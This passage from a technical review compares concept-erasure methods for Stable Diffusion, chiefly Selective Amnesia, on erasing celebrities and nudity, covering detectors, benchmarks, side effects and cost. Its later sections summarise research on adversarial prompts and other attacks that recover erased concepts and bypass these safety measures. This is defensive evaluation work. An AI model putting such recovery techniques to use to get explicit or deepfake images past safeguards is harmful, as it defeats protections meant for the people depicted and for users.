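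The comparison in the table above is also complicated because SA retrained all layers and ESD only the cross-attention layers. This made ESD less likely to disturb other celebrities, but also less likely to work on prompts that don't name the celebrity, such as the one about *Maleficent*. Neither effect could be measured with the 50 test prompts, which all contained the celebrity's name.

### Nudity

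For nudity, Heng and Soh gave the model four words to forget: "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". As substitutes, they used images from the prompt "a person wearing clothes". This time they retrained only the layers outside cross-attention, which affect images under any prompt, as Gandikota and colleagues had recommended. When ESD erased Van Gogh's style through these layers, it also removed traces of that style from other artists' work. This wider effect is a defect when erasing one painter's style but useful for erasing nudity. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) supports the choice, because retraining these layers removed nudity much more effectively there than retraining cross-attention.

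The main test used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected from Lexica, a searchable website of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. They searched for 26 keywords and phrases related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Lexica's search compares the keyword with the images, so the prompts often look innocent, and only 1.5% had toxic wording. As a second test, Heng and Soh generated 1,000 images from the explicit prompt "a photo of a naked person".

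Heng and Soh counted nudity with NudeNet, a free detector. According to its documentation, NudeNet's *Lightweight Nudity Detection*, it labels individual body parts as exposed or covered and gives each a score. They counted exposed parts that scored at least 0.6, so one image can add several detections to the total.

| | I2P: female breasts | I2P: female genitalia | Explicit prompt: female breasts | Explicit prompt: female genitalia |
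|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (1.4) | 295 | 23 | 1,389 | 453 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 154 | 14 | 685 | 201 |
| SLD | 42 | 1 | 351 | 115 |
| ESD | 26 | 1 | 55 | 5 |
| SA | 83 | 16 | 245 | 27 |

SA cut detections of exposed breasts by 82% when the prompt contained the word "naked" and by 72% on I2P. ESD did best on both tests, while SA did better than SLD on the first and worse on I2P. SA also produced fewer exposed breasts than Stable Diffusion 2.1, even though that version's developers had filtered explicit images out of its training data. As with the celebrities, ESD often produced pictures unrelated to the prompt, while SA's remained relevant.

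NudeNet produces both false positives and false negatives. Heng and Soh found that only 10 of the 16 SA images it flagged for female genitalia on I2P actually showed them. NudeNet also labelled male chests as female, so SA's count of 83 is too high. Heng and Soh give no corrected figures for the other methods, and correcting only SA's would make the comparison unfair. Even the corrected genitalia count of 10 is far higher than the single detection for ESD or SLD.

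Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested NudeNet on generated images whose content they knew. More than 99% of the images it flagged contained nudity, but it flagged only 57% of the nude images. This precision is consistent with the false alarms because half of the test images contained nudity. Their figures imply that NudeNet wrongly flagged about one clean image in 400. At that rate, 4,703 mostly clean images would produce about a dozen false alarms, a large number relative to the small counts in the table. The missed nudity matters more for safety, because it may partly explain a low count.

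The measured rate of nudity also depends on how a detector defines it. *TEA* (2026), which introduces a later erasure method, compares two detectors on images that a newer model, FLUX.1-dev, generated from prompts designed to elicit nudity. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images, while LlavaGuard, which judges the whole picture against a safety policy, rated 11.5% of them unsafe. NudeNet can flag exposed skin on a clothed person, which is not enough for LlavaGuard to rate an image unsafe.

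### Why a name is easier to erase

Heng and Soh conclude that SA is better at removing "local" concepts, such as a particular person, than "global" ones such as nudity. A request for Brad Pitt nearly always contains his name, but a prompt can produce a nude image without mentioning nudity. When Schramowski and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a "body" from each of 50 countries, an average of 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and the figure for "japanese body" was more than 75%. They trace this to the training images, where some ethnic terms are associated with pornography.

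SA's failures on I2P fit this explanation. Most of the prompts that still produced nude images contained no explicit terms but referred to artistic styles or figures associated with nudity. SA had trained the model to respond differently to four words, and the theorem behind the method covers only the labels it forgets. Replay and the penalty on changing weights may have contributed to the failures, since they protect the model's response to everything else, including the names of painters known for nudes. ESD retrained the same kind of layers and did much better, so the choice of layers can't explain the gap. Heng and Soh suggest that ESD and SLD benefit from directly using diffusion models' guidance mechanism, and would like to combine ESD's reach with SA's control over the replacement.

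A concept's location in the network may also matter. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved cross-attention layers one at a time from a model with the concept erased into the original and measured how much of the concept disappeared. A few layers accounted for most of the effect for celebrities, while the effect for objects and art styles was spread across more layers and erasure was less reliable. They did not trace nudity this way, so the result supports the distinction between local and global concepts only indirectly.

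The prompts also exaggerate the contrast between the two experiments, because every celebrity prompt contained the name, while most I2P prompts contained none of the four forgotten words. On prompts that named the concept, SA reduced the celebrity scores by 88% and 90% and detections of exposed breasts by 82%. These are different measures, but they suggest that much of SA's difficulty with nudity comes from prompts that don't name it. SA might have shown a similar weakness on prompts that described Brad Pitt without naming him.

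### Picking a substitute by hand

SA needs a person to choose the substitute, and Heng and Soh list this among its limitations. Choosing is quick for two actors but would be a burden for thousands of concepts, and a poor choice can do damage. Their corollary favours substitutes that differ greatly from the original, but it doesn't account for the effect on other concepts.

Later experiments with other methods measured how the choice of substitute affects erasure. Zhang and colleagues varied only the substitute. They found that substitutes overlapping with the target left too much of it behind, while unrelated ones suppressed it strongly but did the most harm to other concepts. The best compromise was a sibling concept, one of the same general kind but without the target's defining features. Bui and colleagues likewise found that replacing the English springer with another spaniel preserved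 other concepts better than replacing it with an empty prompt, and that using a synonym erased almost nothing. These findings suggest that the clown should disturb the model more than the middle-aged man, but Heng and Soh published sample images for the clown and no measurements.

Software can now choose the replacement. Bui and colleagues' method searches for a suitable substitute during training, while Zhang and colleagues have a language model propose candidates and then filter them automatically. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses a language model prompted with a few examples of good and bad choices. For instance, "cat" is a good substitute for "dog", but "pet" is a bad one because pictures of pets often show dogs. The model's suggestions worked about as well as people's.

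For a celebrity, though, the closest sibling is another celebrity. Replacing Brad Pitt with a different famous actor might do little damage to the model, but the model would then produce deepfakes of someone else. Using an anonymous man as the replacement avoids this. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still relies on such choices. It assumes that the user specifies the substitute, and its experiments use "person" for celebrities and "dressed person" for nudity.

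## Independent tests: side effects, cost and recovery of erased concepts

Heng and Soh tested SA in Stable Diffusion on two celebrities and nudity. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), by Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), is a much larger independent test of SA and six other methods. It covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten fictional characters such as Pikachu, and three kinds of NSFW ("not safe for work") content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). Each concept has about 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote 10,000 in English and translated 1,000 of those into each of five other languages. The remaining 1,000 are adversarial prompts, which an algorithm optimises to bring the erased concept back.

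All seven methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Besides SA, ESD and SLD, there were four others. Ablating Concepts, the closest relative of SA, retrains the model to respond to the unwanted concept as it would to a chosen alternative. Receler trains a small add-on network and uses masks to confine its effect to the target. MACE uses masks that mark where the concept appears in an image. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) doesn't train at all, but calculates new cross-attention weights $W$ that minimise

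$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j\|^2$$

Here $c$ is the numerical form of a piece of text, $E$ is the set of texts to erase and $P$ is the set to preserve. The first sum moves the response to each text in $E$ towards a replacement $v^*$, and the second keeps the responses to texts in $P$ as they were. SA's objective has the same two aims, but this one has an exact solution that a computer can find in seconds.

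Moon and colleagues used GIPHY's detector to look for celebrities and another specialised classifier for unsafe content. For characters and styles, they used a vision-language model that was about 83% accurate on test images, so small differences in those two categories mean little.

### What SA removed, and what it damaged

The table shows each measure before and after SA. All rows except the FID give proportions of images.

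| | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | NSFW | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target concept present | 0.628 → 0.002 | 0.638 → 0.199 | 0.683 → 0.163 | 0.647 → 0.327 | 0.649 → 0.173 |
| Target present, adversarial prompts | 0.437 → 0.001 | 0.339 → 0.135 | 0.393 → 0.082 | 0.796 → 0.447 | 0.491 → 0.166 |
| Related concepts generated correctly | 0.482 → 0.099 | 0.698 → 0.127 | 0.578 → 0.199 | 0.609 → 0.097 | 0.592 → 0.131 |
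| FID on ordinary captions | 13.2 → 23.7 | 13.2 → 26.9 | 13.2 → 26.3 | 13.2 → 53.4 | 13.2 → 32.6 |

SA removed celebrities almost completely. It was less successful with styles and characters, even though those prompts also name the target, so prompts that omit the name don't account for all of SA's difficulties. The substitutes may be partly responsible. HUB used "painting" as the substitute for every style and "animated character" for every character, and these broad categories include the things SA was meant to remove. For celebrities it used "a middle aged man" or "woman", as Heng and Soh had.

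The NSFW test was harder because a single model had to forget nudity, violence and disturbing images together, and because the substitute was "people", which, unlike Heng and Soh's "a person wearing clothes", doesn't exclude nudity. No method did well, and even the best, Receler, produced unsafe content in 27% of images.

SA had the worst side effects of the seven methods. Moon and colleagues measured general image quality with 30,000 everyday captions unrelated to the erased concepts, and SA had the highest (worst) FID in every category. The NSFW model raises SA's overall FID to 32.6, but the average over individual concepts is still 26.5, twice the original model's score. They also computed the FID between each retrained model's images and the original model's. SA scored 21.6, and no other method scored above 4.9.

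The damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. For each erased concept, Moon and colleagues picked the 100 dictionary words that were closest to it according to CLIP, the model that encodes Stable Diffusion's prompts, and generated ten images of each. The original model produced the right thing in 59% of these images, UCE's models in 54% and SA's in 13%. After SA erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon animal, the model produced a recognisable banana in two images out of ten, compared with eight before. The number of correct images fell from ten to two for yellow birds and from nine to zero for minions, which are also yellow cartoon characters. ESD did no better on bananas, and MACE's bananas were the wrong colour. Ten images per word is a small sample, but the overall averages are based on many thousands of images.

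This is surprising because SA has two safeguards for other concepts, the EWC penalty and replay. Ablating Concepts used the same substitutes for celebrities and still generated related concepts correctly in 43% of images, against SA's 10%, so the substitutes can't explain the result. The amount of retraining is a more likely cause. Heng and Soh's celebrity settings update every layer and make 200 passes through the substitute images, while HUB gave Ablating Concepts 400 training steps for each celebrity. The replay set may also be too small, as Heng and Soh suspected in their tests on photographs, but HUB's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

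SA's main claimed advantage was that it would replace the concept while still depicting the rest of the prompt. Moon and colleagues tested this too, using a language model to list the other objects in each prompt and a vision-language model to check whether they appeared in the image. They left out NSFW prompts, where the unwanted content tends to affect the whole scene. The results are in the "rest of the prompt" column below.

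| | Target concept | Adversarial prompts | Related concepts | Rest of the prompt | FID | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.649 | 0.491 | 0.592 | 0.564 | 13.2 | – |
| UCE | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.535 | 0.577 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| Receler | 0.086 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| SLD | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.502 | 0.569 | 16.6 | 3.7 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.301 | 0.280 | 0.528 | 0.601 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
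| ESD | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.260 | 0.548 | 14.5 | 4.0 |
| MACE | 0.148 | 0.125 | 0.306 | 0.566 | 15.3 | 4.9 |
| SA | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.131 | 0.508 | 32.6 | 5.7 |

SA came second to last, behind ESD, although Heng and Soh had found ESD's images less relevant to the prompt. Their test counted faces, while HUB's checked only for the other objects in the prompt, regardless of what replaced the erased concept.

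The last column averages each method's rank over nine measures, and SA comes last. Three of the nine measure how well a method removes the target (in English, in other languages and under adversarial prompts), and SA ranks fourth, third and fourth on these. Its poor average comes from the five measures of image quality and preservation, where it ranks sixth or seventh, and from its cost. UCE ranks first, but this overstates how well it removes unsafe content, which still appeared in 60% of images, down from 65%.

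Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, also found that SA suppressed nudity well but harmed image quality. On I2P, the mostly innocent-looking prompts that Heng and Soh had used, it cut the rate of nude images from 17.8% to 6.2%. Its FID was 54.98, the worst they report for any method. That figure isn't comparable with HUB's, because Yoon and colleagues measured distance from the original model's images, not from real photographs. They blame excessive changes to the weights and consider SA and MACE often impractical for real use. Still, at least in this version, the model followed ordinary prompts almost as well as before, scoring 0.776 against 0.803 on a test that checks the content of each image against its caption.

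The two studies disagree about whether SA or ESD is better at removing nudity. ESD's rate on I2P was 14.0% in Yoon and colleagues' test, more than twice SA's, whereas HUB, like Heng and Soh, found that ESD did better on the same prompts. The tests used different detectors and settings. REAL Lab Imperial, whose *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* is a project to standardise such tests, says results from separate papers are difficult to compare because researchers evaluate erasure methods with different data, measures and settings.

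### Why SA is so expensive

In HUB, SA took 476 hours on a single A6000 graphics processor (GPU) to erase one celebrity, style or character, and 569 hours for the NSFW model. UCE took about six seconds, and none of the other methods took much more than two and a half hours. Heng and Soh report a far lower time for SA of about 20 hours on four A6000s (80 GPU-hours). They also report getting similar results in preliminary experiments in six hours on two GPUs (12 GPU-hours) after adjusting the settings.

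Part of the gap is because Heng and Soh's 20 hours covers only training, while HUB's total also includes preparation. For SA, that means generating thousands of images and calculating the Fisher information. HUB also used the original settings, not the faster ones.

The Fisher calculation is slow because a diffusion model's ELBO is a sum over all the noise steps. Ordinary training can use a single random step for each image because the errors average out over many updates. This shortcut doesn't work for the Fisher information, which is calculated from the square of the total slope. If there were only two steps, with slopes of 3 and −2 for a certain weight, the square of the total would be 1. Squaring each slope before adding would give 13, which would make the weight look far more important than it is. An exact calculation therefore has to run the network at every step for every image. With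 5,000 images and Stable Diffusion's 1,000 steps, that is five million runs, each followed by a calculation of the slopes.

If those runs accounted for the whole difference between 476 and 80 GPU-hours, each would take about 0.29 seconds, which is plausible. This is only a rough estimate, because Moon and colleagues attribute the computing time to the Fisher calculation and the 200 passes of training without saying how much each contributed.

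Erasing each concept could take less computing time in practice, because the Fisher information and the replay images depend on the original model, not on the concept to be erased. A developer could compute them once and reuse them for many separate retrainings. Even by HUB's figure, SA takes far less computing time than training a new model. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, 2025) reports that training one version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours on a faster type of GPU, as many hours as some 300 erasures. But SA competes with methods that finish in seconds or hours, most of which also do less damage.

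### Recovering an erased concept

Under HUB's adversarial prompts, SA's models produced the erased celebrity in 0.1% of images and unsafe content in 44.7%. The low celebrity figure could partly reflect general damage rather than protection against attacks, because a model that has become worse at generating everything will also be worse at generating what an attacker wants.

HUB doesn't test this directly, but if SA were selective, HUB's figures should show the target declining much more than related concepts. They do for celebrities. Under ordinary prompts, the target celebrities appeared 0.3% as often as before, while related concepts were drawn correctly 21% as often. Damage alone can't explain such a large difference. For styles, though, the target appeared 31% as often as before, and related concepts were drawn correctly only 18% as often. For NSFW content, the figures were 51% and 16%.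 In those two categories, damage may account for much of what looks like forgetting. The comparison is rough because the target and the related concepts had different prompts and detectors.

For celebrities, UCE matched SA's 0.1% under adversarial prompts without such damage. Its FID was 13.7, close to the original model's 13.2. But UCE offered almost no protection against unsafe content, and no method got the rate for that content below 36% under adversarial prompts. Yoon and colleagues also tested four other collections of adversarial prompts for nudity. These attacks succeeded against SA 21% to 62% of the time, depending on the collection, and all four succeeded more often against ESD.

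Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used a stronger recovery method in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Without changing the weights of SA's models, they raised detection of the erased celebrities from 4.8% to 67.1%. They recovered concepts erased by each of the seven methods they examined and concluded that erasing concepts after training "provides a false sense of security". Recovery worked much less well for concepts that a model had hardly encountered in training, which is good evidence that the erased concepts were still in the weights.

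Pham and colleagues report that all seven methods work when the prompt names the concept, but this slightly overstates SA's success. A model retrained with SA to forget churches still produced a recognisable church in 56% of images, compared with 80% before. SA was effective against prompts that named most of the other objects or either of the two celebrities.

These findings are compatible with each other and with SA's theorem, which covers only the forgotten prompts. SA can work for those prompts while other inputs still recover the concept. How much this matters depends on who has access to the model's weights. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who does, as anyone would if the developer released them. If a company keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own servers, the results for typed prompts are more relevant. An ordinary user who types a celebrity's name will usually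 get a picture of someone else.

### Concept erasure in 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, call making erasure robust without harming other concepts "a central, unsolved problem". They trace part of it to choosing one word to erase and one fixed target to replace it. When they used ESD to erase "nudity", the model's response to "naked" changed considerably, but its responses to "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less. About 20% of their test prompts still produced nudity, and adversarial changes to the prompts raised this to 76%. SA's list of four forgotten words only partly addresses this problem.

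Li and colleagues let an algorithm search for the replacement target during training. Adding this to ESD reduced the two rates to 6% and 26%. Their full method also protects other concepts without any replay images, by penalising the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones. This is EWC with the same Fisher information for every weight. It avoids SA's most demanding calculation, but this kind of equal penalty hampered new learning in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments. When the update that protects old abilities conflicts with the one that erases the concept, AEGIS removes the conflicting part of the protective update.

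Erasing many concepts from one model brings further damage. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, show that as Stable Diffusion forgets more celebrities, it gradually loses the ability to generate a person at all. They credit SA with an early attempt to protect other concepts using ideas from lifelong learning, another name for continual learning, and their own solution has a parallel in that field too. They group the concepts to be erased under a parent, such as "person" for celebrities or "bird" for macaws and bald eagles, and add two small matrices $A$ and $B$ to a layer's weights:

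$$W' = W + AB$$

Tu and colleagues fix $B$ in advance and train only $A$. If $Bh = 0$ for an input $h$, changing $A$ does not affect the output. They choose $B$ so that this is approximately true of the parent concept. EWC penalizes harmful changes, whereas this design is meant to prevent them. However, the design protects only the parent concepts that someone has identified, while EWC is meant to protect whatever the model can do.

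Other recent methods avoid retraining the whole model. *SAEmnesia* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler features, and trains individual neurons to correspond to particular concepts. It reports a 28.4% improvement in erasure accuracy when removing nine objects one after another. SAFREE, Yoon and colleagues' method, leaves the weights alone and shifts the numerical form of the prompt away from unwanted concepts. It let through less nudity than SA on I2P (3.4% against 6.2%), with a lower FID and no training, though SA resisted two of the four adversarial collections better. Tu and colleagues point out, however, that users can disable SAFREE as easily as SLD.
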